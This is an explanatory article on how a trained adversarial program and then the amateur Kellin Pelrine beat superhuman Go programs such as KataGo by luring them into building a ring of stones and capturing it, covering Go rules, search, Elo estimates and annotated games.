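# How human players beat superhuman Go programs by encirclement

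## Go, Go programs and how their strength is measured

In 2022 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, beat KataGo without computer help. KataGo is a program that ordinarily defeats any human professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023), which Pelrine co-wrote, reports that he won 14 of 15 games against one bot built on KataGo.

He led the program to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. "Surrounded" here means that he enclosed the program's stones. A newcomer will probably picture him enclosing an empty area instead, because Go is mostly a contest for empty territory.

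### Stones, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed, but they can be captured and removed from the board.

An empty point directly next to a stone, along a line, not diagonally, is a liberty of that stone. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties, so two neighbouring stones in open space have six between them. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain takes the whole chain off the board. A chain with only one liberty left is in atari, and the opponent can remove it in a single move even if it has forty stones.

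Under most rule sets, a player may not place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless placing it captures opposing stones. A player also may not recreate an earlier position, because otherwise the two players could capture and recapture single stones forever. This kind of repeating capture is called a ko.

The ban on playing without liberties gives rise to the idea of an eye, an empty point or small empty area enclosed by a group of stones. (Players loosely use "group" to mean one chain or several nearby chains that live or die together.) If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill every liberty outside it and then play into the eye, because that last stone makes a capture. If the group has two separate eyes, the opponent can't play in either, because the stone would have no liberties and, with the other eye still open, would capture nothing. Such a group is alive, and its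 owner doesn't need to defend it. A group that cannot make two eyes, connect to a living group or capture its way out is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

Sometimes two opposing groups shut each other in and neither has two eyes. Each can then survive only by capturing the other, so the players take turns filling each other's liberties in a capturing race. In the simple case, the side with fewer liberties loses, and if the counts are equal, the side to move wins. In a standoff, known as seki, whoever attacks first loses stones, so both sides leave the position alone and both groups survive.

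The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, each player counts the points their stones occupy plus the empty points those stones surround. White adds a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives 7.5 points as typical; Wang and colleagues ran their matches at 6.5. The half point rules out a draw. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. Matches between programs use automatic scoring, so a stone that human players would remove as dead may stay on the board and prevent the opponent from counting the empty points around it.

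Under area scoring, one capture can erase a very large lead and settle the game. If a player loses forty stones and the opponent takes over the ground, the player loses forty points and the opponent gains forty, a swing of about eighty.

Amateur ranks start at around 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu, then count up from 1 dan to about 7 dan, or 9 dan on some internet servers. Professionals have a separate dan scale. One amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player gets on the board before the stronger player's first move. The customary maximum is nine stones. Wang and colleagues judge that a human professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

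### A ring of stones

A cyclic group is a set of connected stones of one colour that forms a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones, which are called the inside group. Wang and colleagues contrast this ring with an ordinary group, which branches like a tree. In the games published on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the program surrounds the attacker's inside group, and the attacker then surrounds that ring.

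A ring of stones can be captured like any other group, although it looks strong because its length tends to give it plenty of liberties and the stones inside it are often dead. The space in the middle cannot serve as an eye while enemy stones hold it and can defend themselves. Once the opponent has also closed off the outside, the ring needs two eyes, or it needs to win a capturing race against either the inside group or some of the stones that surround it.

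Suppose a black ring has no eyes and six liberties, all on the outside, and the white group inside it has eight liberties, none shared with the ring. Black moves first but needs eight moves to capture the white group, while White needs only six to capture the ring, so Black loses the race. This calculation does not depend on the black stones forming a ring.

A ring does help its owner in one way, by letting a group live with two eyes that look false. An eye is false if it lies where two otherwise unconnected chains meet, because the opponent can threaten one chain by itself and force the owner to fill the eye in. In a ring, the same two chains may meet again on the far side. If they share an eye at each meeting point, neither chain can run out of liberties, and the two eyes are enough to live. Some rings are therefore alive and others dead, and Wang and colleagues examined examples of both.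 A player has to count each time, and few players, human or machine, get much practice because complete rings seldom arise in normal games.

### How a program picks its move

KataGo follows a design that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced with AlphaGo and later simplified. A neural network takes in the board and produces two outputs that matter during play. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability, roughly estimating how likely a strong player would be to choose it. The value network estimates the chance of winning from the position. Despite their names, the two are usually separate sets of output layers on one shared network.

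A Go program can play using the policy network alone, by always choosing the network's top-ranked move. Researchers call this playing without search, or with one visit. It is fast and already very strong, but the program normally adds a tree search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy network to a player's intuition and the search to a player's mental simulation of a move, the opponent's likely reply, the player's own next move, and so on.

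Each visit in the search starts at the current position and follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the search tree. The program adds that position to the tree, takes the value network's estimate for it, and updates the average for every move along the way. In choosing which moves to follow, the program prefers those that the policy network rates highly and those that have scored well so far, with some allowance for moves it has barely tried. When it reaches its limit on visits, it usually plays the move with the most visits.

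More visits therefore mean deeper and broader reading, but the program reads selectively and rarely to the end of the game. Most of the numbers it averages are the value network's estimates of unfinished positions. If the network misjudges whether a large group is alive, the search has to reach the capture, or come close to it, before it adds a more accurate estimate to the tree.

The network learns from games the program plays against itself. KataGo began with random moves and no human games. Training adjusts the policy network to predict how the search spread its visits over the moves, and the value network to predict who went on to win. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better results to learn from.

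Wu, who created KataGo, describes several refinements. On a quarter of the turns, the program ran a full search of 600 visits at first and up to 1,000 later, and it kept only those turns as training examples for the network. On the other turns it used 100 to 200 visits, which let it finish far more games. This helps the value network, which has only one result per game to learn from. KataGo also mixed random noise into the policy network's probabilities at the start of each full search to find moves it would otherwise miss. A new version of the network replaced the current one only after winning at least 100 of 200 test games against it. In all of these games, the program's opponent was a copy of itself.

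KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. These predictions speed up training because a win or loss alone doesn't identify which part of the board decided the game. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo doesn't use them to choose moves. Wu also designed the network's input to mark each chain that has exactly one, two or three liberties, and each chain that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long forced chase across the board. Beginners learn ladders early, but they are hard for neural networks. The input doesn't distinguish between chains with four or more liberties, so the network has to work out their exact counts from the layout.

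### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Before AlphaGo, programs played at amateur level. GNU Go, an older free program, ranks at about 10 or 11 kyu on the KGS internet server, and Pachi, a later one that relied on tree search, reached about 2 dan there. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after he played an unexpected wedge in the centre at move 78 and AlphaGo replied badly. He later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated", as quoted by Gleave and colleagues.

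DeepMind followed in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, and then with AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess and shogi too. DeepMind released neither program, so others rebuilt them. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, and volunteers supplied its computing power over several years. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors in about two weeks, and a version of it won all 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30.

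Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo in 2019. His main training run lasted 19 days on at most 28 processors and produced 4.2 million games, using about a fiftieth of the computation that ELF OpenGo had used. KataGo then beat ELF OpenGo in three 400-game matches, winning 239, 246 and 254 games, a clear but not overwhelming edge. It continued training afterwards on volunteers' hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked in 2022 had taken at least 15,881 processor-days to train, some thirty times as much as the original run, and about 57 million games of self-play. By then both amateurs and professionals were practising against KataGo and using it to analyse their own games.

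### How strong is "superhuman"?

KataGo has never played a long series of serious games against the world's best professionals, so its strength in human terms is an estimate. The usual scale is Elo, a rating system in which a player rated d points above another has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A gap of 240 points means about four wins in five, which was AlphaGo's result against Lee, and 400 points means about ten wins in eleven. The website goratings.org publishes such ratings for professional players, and the highest was 3,845 when Wang and colleagues did their work.

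To place KataGo on that scale they linked several sets of results:

1. ELF OpenGo, at 80,000 visits per move, had won those 20 games against professionals. They assumed that it would beat even the top human at least nine times in ten and put it 400 points above him, at 4,245.
2. The final version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4,395.
3. KataGo's original 2019 network was slightly stronger than that version when both used 1,600 visits. Assuming that the two would stay level with more search, they gave it 4,395 at 80,000 visits.
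4. Cutting the 2019 network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points.
5. The 2022 network, playing without search, won only 27 of 3,200 games against the 2019 network at 1,600 visits. That puts it another 823 points down, at about 2,738.

This is the level of a weak professional, and the network reaches it without searching ahead. A search of eight visits raises the 2022 network to about 3,063, within the world's top 500, and at around 128 visits it passes the best humans. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended the same scale to KataGo's later networks. The figure for 4,096 visits below follows from that paper's comparison of the 2022 network with a modified version.

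| Player | Estimated Elo | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no search | 2,738 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 8 visits | 3,063 | Wang and colleagues |
| Top-rated human, 2022 | 3,845 | Wang and colleagues |
| Highest human rating on record, May 2024 | 3,877 | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023 network, 64 visits | 3,951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024 network, 64 visits | 3,967 | Tseng and colleagues |
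| 2022 network, 512 visits | 4,500 | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022 network, 4,096 visits | about 5,120 | Tseng and colleagues |

These estimates depend on many linked steps, and the first is less certain than it looks. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a 20–0 record shows only that the win rate is at least about 83 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. Starting from 83 per cent would lower every estimate for the 2022 network by about 120 points.

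Their attempt to rate a private copy of AlphaZero at 800 visits, which had played neither KataGo nor any human, shows how uncertain such estimates can be. Working up from GNU Go, they got 3,174, the level of a strong professional. Working up from Pachi, they got 3,419 or 3,813, depending on how strong they assumed Pachi to be. The spread is more than 600 points, about as wide as the gap between the top human and the 2022 network at 512 visits. The KataGo estimate should be somewhat more reliable, because ELF OpenGo had played top professionals, whereas GNU Go and Pachi are so much weaker than AlphaZero that small errors in the calculation become very large. Still, 128 visits is best treated as a rough threshold for superhuman play. At several thousand visits, KataGo would be superhuman even if its estimated rating were off by this much.

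Play on KGS is a separate check on the bottom of the scale. Bots that ran a slightly older KataGo network without search ranked there among the top 100 or so European players, which fits the estimate of weak professional strength. Wang and colleagues caution that people concentrate less online than in tournaments, that some cheat by using programs, and that humans can play the same unchanging bot repeatedly until they find a strategy that works.

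Each comparison in the chain also assumes that results are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C by a margin that one can calculate from the other two. The Elo formula makes this assumption because it gives each player a single rating, whoever the opponent is. Taken literally, the formula predicts that the best human of 2022 would win about one game in 1,600 against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, and that an amateur would win far fewer.

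## The trained attacker that found the weakness

An Elo rating predicts results against opponents who are simply good at Go. An opponent who prepares for one particular program may do far better than the rating suggests, especially if the program never changes. A trained attacker is a program built on this idea. It learns only to beat one fixed target program, and it doesn't matter how it does against anyone else. (The research papers call the attacker an "adversary" or "adversarial policy" and the target a "victim".)

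In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero to estimate the copy's exploitability, meaning how much more than the game's fair value the best possible opponent could win against it. Nobody can compute the best possible opponent in Go, so the attacker only approximates it, and its results give a lower bound on exploitability. Wang and colleagues put the attacker's final win rate at 90 per cent against the copy without search and 65 per cent against the copy with 800 visits.

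The attacker won because the automatic count left its dead stones on the board. The attacker delayed passing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to AlphaZero, whose value network had rated the final position as a certain win for AlphaZero.

### How the attacker learns

Wang and colleagues used a frozen copy of KataGo as the target. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and get back its move probabilities, but it had no access to the network's weights. The attacker's own network was a much smaller version of KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position. It started from random weights.

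In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides' moves. The attacker instead played against KataGo and learned only from its own turns, so that it would not learn to play like KataGo.

The search also needed changing. A normal tree search assumes that the opponent will look for the best reply, so it discards any trap that a good opponent would avoid. The attacker's search uses KataGo's network to predict what KataGo will do. At its own turns in the tree, it follows the move c with the highest value of

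V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

V(c) is the average of the attacker's value estimates for positions beyond that move, P(c) is the probability that its policy network gives the move, N counts the positions searched from the current one, n(c) counts those searched beyond c, and α is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. KataGo's search uses the same formula. At KataGo's turns, the attacker's search draws a reply at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy network, instead of maximising or minimising anything. The counts and averages exclude positions where it is KataGo's turn, unless the game is over.

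This predicts KataGo's moves very well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the attacker's tree. The predictions improved, but the method took too much computation to be practical against a target with many visits. Their main results come from the faster method, with the attacker searching 600 visits per move.

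An attacker that starts as a random network loses every game against a strong program and so has nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues had run into this problem in chess, where their attacker learned to beat an AlphaZero network from early in its training but never one trained for at least twice as long. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum in which the attacker first played an old, weaker KataGo network and moved on to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a set threshold.

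### The passing trick

The first successful attacker trained against six KataGo networks, all playing without search, finishing with the 2022 network. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days on Nvidia V100s (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), about 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed, and the game ended. The match rules removed stray stones only from "pass-alive" areas, where the opponent could not capture the surrounding group even if its owner passed on every turn. KataGo had passed before making its area pass-alive, so the stray stones stayed and the empty points around them did not count.

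In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its value network gave it more than a 99.5 per cent chance of winning and predicted a winning margin of 134.5 points on average. In the games it lost, it was one move from losing by 86 points. The attacker's tiny network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network could solve the problem. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's self-play had included too few such positions.

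Many Go players were unimpressed. Lan, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that the attacker won only because the computer counted the board with dead stones still on it, and that by any realistic judgement KataGo had won. Others suspected that KataGo was passing because of optional settings that make it pass as a human would once a game is decided.

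Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched these settings off. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and the rules used in the matches were at least as common in its training as any other set. KataGo therefore lost under rules it had been "both trained and configured to use". Training varied the rules widely, and Wu estimated that this set accounted for a few per cent of the training, or perhaps 10 to 20 per cent if one ignores differences that don't matter here.

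This rules out the courtesy theory, but Lan and colleagues' objection still stands, because a person who tried the trick at a Go club would lose. The trick also failed when KataGo read ahead even a little. The attacker's win rate dropped to 15.3 per cent at 8 visits, and at 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo. On this evidence alone, KataGo was safe at superhuman settings.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The passing attacker lost every game against the repaired program, in tests of at least 1,000 games.

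The repair introduced a new weakness. In a seki, a standoff where whoever attacks first loses stones, the correct move is often to pass, but the repaired KataGo couldn't. One attacker, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these standoffs and wait for KataGo to ruin its own position. It consistently beat the repaired program but lost to the original. Any later win against the repaired program could also have depended on the repair, so it needed checking with the passing rule switched off.

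### The attack that emerged next

Wang and colleagues repeated the training from random weights, with the passing rule on and a curriculum that now had 28 stages. The attacker first played an early KataGo network about as small as its own, then later networks up to the 2022 one, all without search. After that, it played only the 2022 network, whose search roughly doubled at each stage, from 2 visits to 131,072. To advance, the attacker had to win half its games in the early stages and three-quarters once the target began to search.

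During training, the attacker discovered the cyclic attack, which encircles a ring of stones. Pelrine later learned it from the attacker's games. Nobody had programmed the attack in, and the researchers learned only afterwards that Go programs have trouble with rings.

The attacker arrived at encirclement gradually, as Pelrine found by studying games sampled throughout the 545 million training steps. Early on, it beat weak networks by exploiting assorted miscounts of liberties, with no plan that he could make out. By about 220 million steps, its plan was to let KataGo build a huge group, surround it with kos and with single stones that KataGo could capture at once, and wait for KataGo to fill one of its own last two liberties. The group was sometimes a ring, but more often not. The plan worked against the 2022 network without search, but almost never when that network searched with 4,096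 visits. From about 270 million steps the attacker relied mostly on rings, but it did not start beating a KataGo that searched deeply until near 500 million.

The weakest network in the curriculum became harder to beat as the attacker improved. Like human beginners, that network often made unnecessary captures and defensive moves, and some of them happened to save the group in danger. The stronger networks rated such moves low and played elsewhere.

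The final attacker produced these results:

| Target program | Visits per move | Passing rule | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo network | no search | on | 1,048 of 1,048 games |
| 2022 KataGo network | no search | off | all of 1,000 games |
| 2022 KataGo network | 4,096 | on | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 2022 KataGo network | 4,096 | off | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | none | 8 of 132 games |
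| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | none | 5 of 142 games |

The fourth row matters most because KataGo is far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and the version without the passing rule is the one people use. The attacker did slightly better against this version than against the repaired one, so it was not exploiting the repair.

The scoring objection is weak for these games because the attacker captures a large group, and the victim loses those points under any rules. The attacker won eight of the ten sample games at 4,096 visits on *Adversarial policies in Go*, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up almost the whole board to set up the capture, so it loses by a wide margin when the attempt fails.

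Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about a hundred times as much computation as the passing attacker and at most about 14 per cent of what KataGo's own training had taken. The cyclic attacker played only about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total. Most of the computation went into the late stages, where KataGo searched tens of thousands of visits for every move. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6 per cent as much computation as KataGo, won 94 per cent of its games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits.

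Timbers and colleagues explain why it matters how much training an attacker needs to find a winning strategy. A perfect opponent would always beat both a chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that always resigns, so the two are equally exploitable in theory, but the first program's weakness takes more training to find. Finding KataGo's passing error took little training and finding its trouble with rings took a lot, though both took much less than training KataGo itself.

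### A weak player with one very good trick

One of the paper's authors, a novice at Go, played the cyclic attacker twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also put it on the KGS server for a month under the name Adversary 0. It played more than 2,300 games against the public and settled at around 17 kyu, six or seven ranks below GNU Go.

The attacker won 97.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, which under the Elo formula implies a lead of about 620 points. KataGo's 2022 network at 4,096 visits has an estimated rating of 5,120, so the attacker's rating would be roughly 5,740, some 1,900 points above the best human in the world. Yet it loses to beginners, so no single rating can describe its strength.

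The games against humans understate the attacker's strength a little, because its search was still predicting the replies of KataGo without search instead of a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since the attacker often failed even against other versions of KataGo. It also made mistakes against KataGo. In four of ten losses that Pelrine examined, it could have captured the ring at once, or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo escape. In some of these, its search had wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend.

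The attacker had also never trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Both programs beat the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits more often than not, which puts them at about superhuman strength. Thirteen wins in 274 games is therefore remarkable for a 17-kyu player, but too few to show how vulnerable the two programs are. They may judge rings better than KataGo does, or the attacker may have mispredicted their moves.

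### Weaknesses that people already knew about

Programmers had known for years that strong Go programs make strange mistakes. Wang and colleagues list several, drawing on discussions with Wu. Programs misread ladders, even with thousands of visits per move. They occasionally miss that a very large group is about to run out of liberties. They go wrong in a few extremely complicated openings, such as the Flying Dagger, where one unusual move is essential. They can also lose to "mirror Go", in which the opponent copies each move on the opposite side of the board, unless a good move happens to break the symmetry. Wu had patched KataGo by hand for the first three. He gave it inputs for ladders and liberties and added a large collection of opening variations to its training.

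Wu also knew that programs judged rings badly, but rings were so rare in normal play that this seemed to matter little. Nobody had shown that an opponent could produce one in game after game.

The project grew out of a position that Michael Dennis, another of the paper's authors, devised to confuse KataGo. In one hand-made example, Black has a row of unconnected groups and wins by following a simple rule: if White plays between two of them, join those two, and otherwise join any other two. When KataGo played both sides, it lost as Black 40 per cent of the time. But a position like that is unlikely to arise in a real game, and KataGo's own moves would have to help create it.

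Lan and colleagues searched automatically for positions that Go programs misplay. They took records of finished games and added one or two meaningless stones, mostly inside territory that one player already owned. They counted a stone as meaningless if KataGo, searching 800 visits, estimated a chance of winning within 10 percentage points of its estimate after a pass. Then they looked for positions where the added stones led a target program to a move that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points.

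The researchers tested KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. When KataGo played without search, two added stones were enough to produce such a blunder somewhere in every game. At 50 visits, the method still worked in 68 per cent of the games. Three amateurs, ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan, reviewed 100 examples drawn from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. The amateurs could confirm every blunder made without search, but only 70 per cent of those made with search, which were subtler.

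This is good evidence that the programs' judgement is brittle, but it doesn't give an opponent a way to win, because players can't add two extra stones to the board. Lan and colleagues named this as the main limit of their work and suggested training an attacker to steer a program into its blind spots. At the time they knew only of the passing attacker, which they thought had not done this. Wang and colleagues added the cyclic attacker in a later version of their paper, and it steered programs into a blind spot from an empty board, using legal moves.

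### Could a person do the same?

A trained attacker that wins nearly every game proves that at least one way of playing beats the network, however high its rating. An attacker's failure is much weaker evidence that the network has no such weakness, because the training may have got stuck, as it did for Timbers and colleagues in chess.

The machine games did not show whether a human could use the method. The attacker had played about a million practice games against an opponent that never changed, and at every move it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's likely reply. If its wins depended on using those predictions to find the one sequence that this particular network would respond to badly, no human could copy it.

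Some of the evidence suggested otherwise. The attacker played at a 17-kyu level, so it wasn't winning through general skill. Giving it more than 600 visits per move didn't improve its results, so it didn't seem to need deep reading. It also won a few games against two programs whose replies it was predicting wrongly.

But crude imitations didn't work. Wang and colleagues wrote four simple scripts, some inspired by the trained attackers, which played at random, around the edge, in a spiral, or by mirroring the opponent. The edge script won 45 per cent of its games as White against the original KataGo without search, largely thanks to komi. None of the four did well once KataGo had 4 visits, and against the repaired program they almost never won even without search. A human would need to understand what the attacker was doing with the ring, and do it without being able to look up KataGo's next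 move.

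## How the encirclement is built, move by move

Pelrine learned the method by studying the trained attacker's games and used it without access to KataGo's network. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, which draws on a Financial Times report, quotes him as saying the method was "not completely trivial" but "not super-difficult" to learn. Wang and colleagues describe the plan in three steps. The attacker sets up an inside group and gets the program to surround it, then surrounds the resulting ring, and finally makes the capture certain before the program defends. Throughout, the attacker must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

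### Getting the program to build a ring

The inside group has to be worth attacking and able to last. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research, recommends a small group in the opponent's territory with barely enough room to live. The group only has to fill the space where the ring might have made eyes and hold out longer than the ring, so it doesn't need to live.

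Surrounding such a group is ordinary good play, so the program builds most of the ring unprompted. The attacker has to make sure the two ends meet, which Pelrine did by setting up positions where the program's best move also closed the gap.

He could often predict the program's replies from general knowledge of Go. FAR AI, a research organisation where several of the paper's authors work, comments on one of his later wins, from May 2024, in *Positional adversarial training*. His 27th move looks odd, but he meant it to draw one particular reply at once and another at move 36, and both helped to outline the ring. Later he pushed KataGo into capturing a stone, which gave the ring an eye. He aimed for an eye again in a game that July, because eyes had seemed to help some earlier attacks.

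The plan also needs space. Wang and colleagues' attacker could play on boards as small as 7 by 7, but it built rings and won games only on boards of 12 by 12 or larger.

### Closing the outside

The outer encirclement starts loosely, with stones some distance apart. They don't have to form a living group at first, as long as they separate the ring from the program's other stones. A solid wall would be safer but take more moves, and the attacker can't spare many. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* points out that the attacker can also start the encirclement later, from dead stones in territory the program firmly controls.

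If the wall is loose, the ring can survive by breaking through a gap to connect to a living group, making two eyes, capturing the inside group or part of the wall, or reaching a standoff (seki). The attacker has to remove these options one at a time, and the program gets a turn after each move.

Pelrine nearly failed in more than one of these ways when he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits in July 2024. At move 21, he used a standard technique to gain liberties for a group he would later need in the wall. The ring threatened to escape at moves 172 and 180, and he finished walling it off only at move 191. KataGo's last chance came at move 232, when it could have attacked his group in the top left and forced a seki between that group and the ring. The seki would have made the ring safe and given KataGo unlimited time to capture another part of the wall. KataGo played a different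 move, Pelrine filled another liberty, and he captured the ring at move 253.

Even a successful capture can come too late or be too small to win the game. In the one game of 15 that Pelrine lost to the KataGo-based bot, he captured the ring, but the bot still had enough points elsewhere to win, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, an amateur who tried the idea describes killing a large KataGo group and losing anyway after neglecting the rest of the board.

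### The capturing race

Once the wall is closed and the ring can't make two eyes, the outcome usually depends on a capturing race. For example, suppose the ring and the inside group have seven liberties each, neither has an eye, they share no liberties, and it is the program's turn. Under these conditions, the side to move wins if it has at least as many liberties as its opponent, so the program can win.

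| | Program attacks the inside group at once | Program plays elsewhere once, then attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ring 7, inside group 7 | ring 7, inside group 7 |
| After one turn each | ring 6, inside group 6 | ring 6, inside group 7 |
| After three turns each | ring 4, inside group 4 | ring 4, inside group 5 |
| After six turns each | ring 1, inside group 1 | ring 1, inside group 2 |
| Result | program captures the inside group | attacker captures the ring |

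If it is the program's turn, its ring has L liberties and the inside group has I, the program can play elsewhere L − I times and still save the ring. With seven liberties against seven, it can't do so even once; with ten against seven, it can do so three times, but a fourth loses the ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises the attacker to start filling liberties even when the count looks hopeless, because the attacker gains a move each time the program plays elsewhere.

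Counting is harder in real positions. If the two groups share a liberty, filling it takes a liberty from both. Making an eye can turn a shared liberty into a private one, but this takes a turn. Nordic Go Dojo's *Semeai 101* works through a race in which White makes such an eye. Both sides then have four liberties, but Black is to move and wins by one move, so White didn't have time to make the eye.

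Some liberties also take more than one move to fill. *Counting Liberties in Go Capturing Races* separates liberties that a player can fill directly from those that first need preparatory moves elsewhere. It also notes that an eye is worth at least as many liberties as it has empty points. A large eye can be worth more, because its owner can capture the stones the opponent plays inside it and make the opponent start again. An inside group that players would call dead may therefore hold out for a long time.

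The program can also race against the stones outside. If part of the wall has fewer liberties than the ring and can't escape, the program can capture that part and free the ring. The wall therefore needs extra liberties as much as the inside group does.

In the right-hand column of the table, the program loses the race on its first turn, when the ring still has all seven liberties and the attacker needs seven more moves to capture it. Nothing will be in atari for some time. Pelrine's even game against JBXKata005, the KataGo-based bot, followed this pattern. By move 189 the ring could no longer avoid capture, although it still had several liberties, and by move 237 he had captured it.

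### Moves elsewhere as a distraction

According to Engadget and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, Pelrine said that he distracted the program by playing in other areas while he closed the encirclement. It is less obvious why this would help in a capturing race, because a move elsewhere uses up one of the attacker's turns. If the program answers there, the race is unchanged and it is the attacker's turn again. If the program defends the ring instead, the attacker has lost a move in the race.

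A distraction has to do more than pass the time. It can gain territory the attacker will need in the final count, place a stone that later becomes part of the wall, or leave the program a valuable move away from the ring. The most effective distractions make a threat and take one of the ring's liberties at the same time.

Pelrine found such a move in the May 2024 game, against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. His move 277 threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. If KataGo had connected the tail, it would have lost the entire ring. KataGo played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail. KataGo could still have saved the rest of the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the inside group. It played elsewhere again, and Pelrine decided the race by filling another liberty.

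This win came after more than 20 attempts. In several, he had completed every earlier step, but KataGo had defended in time. FAR AI suggests that the final threat needs to look harmless to the ring, for example by being a natural move for some other reason. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests largely on one successful game, against a network that had already trained on ring positions. Distraction may have mattered less against the earlier programs. According to Vice, Pelrine said the bot didn't notice its vulnerability even when he had nearly completed the encirclement.

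### A game against KataGo at 100,000 visits

For this game KataGo used a network that Wu had recently trained for a tournament. FAR AI expected it to be at least as strong as the 2022 network. Pelrine played White.

By move 36, Pelrine had an inside group towards the top right. Over the next 60 moves, KataGo's stones spread around it until the ring had only one gap. By move 95, Pelrine had made that gap the best place for KataGo, as Black, to play. A strong human might well have filled it too, since KataGo's mistake came afterwards.

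By move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo could still have defended it, so he had to make the capture certain first. By move 210 none of Black's stones in the top right could avoid capture, and KataGo resigned. KataGo had 44 turns between those two points, although it may have been too late to save the ring on many of them.

The other annotated games took a similar amount of time:

| Pelrine's opponent | Inside group or outline of the ring in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigned |
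|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

In the game against Leela Zero, Pelrine took a clear risk to complete the encirclement. After move 95 he could have connected his own stones safely, but he played a move that helped to encircle the ring instead. The encirclement succeeded. At move 156 Leela Zero could still have survived by capturing one of the groups around the ring, but it didn't do so in time.

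### The game with nine handicap stones

A nine-stone handicap gives Black a strong position in every part of the board before White has played. This makes the attack harder, because White's capture has to make up for the head start and every white group starts among black stones. Wang and colleagues note that Pelrine found the inside group slightly harder to set up because the bot had it surrounded from the beginning.

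Pelrine had the group in place by move 38. By move 141 he had completely surrounded the ring, but his line was full of defects. The bot, playing Black, could easily have made two eyes inside the line or captured some of the stones that held it together, but it did neither. By move 227 Pelrine had captured the ring, and the bot resigned.

This game is the best evidence that the method doesn't depend on outplaying the program in the fight around the ring. Pelrine's encirclement was unsound for at least part of the game, and a competent opponent would have broken it. He could rely on it because he expected the bot not to break it. The other games are weaker evidence because in those he may have built a sound trap that the program responded to too late.

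### How the trained attacker plays it

Pelrine's commentary on one of the trained attacker's wins shows a cruder version of the plan. The attacker played White against the 2022 network, which had the passing rule switched on and searched 1,600 visits per move. The attacker opened poorly. By move 9 KataGo, playing Black, had an advantage that would normally decide a high-level game, and it estimated its chance of winning at above 90 per cent.

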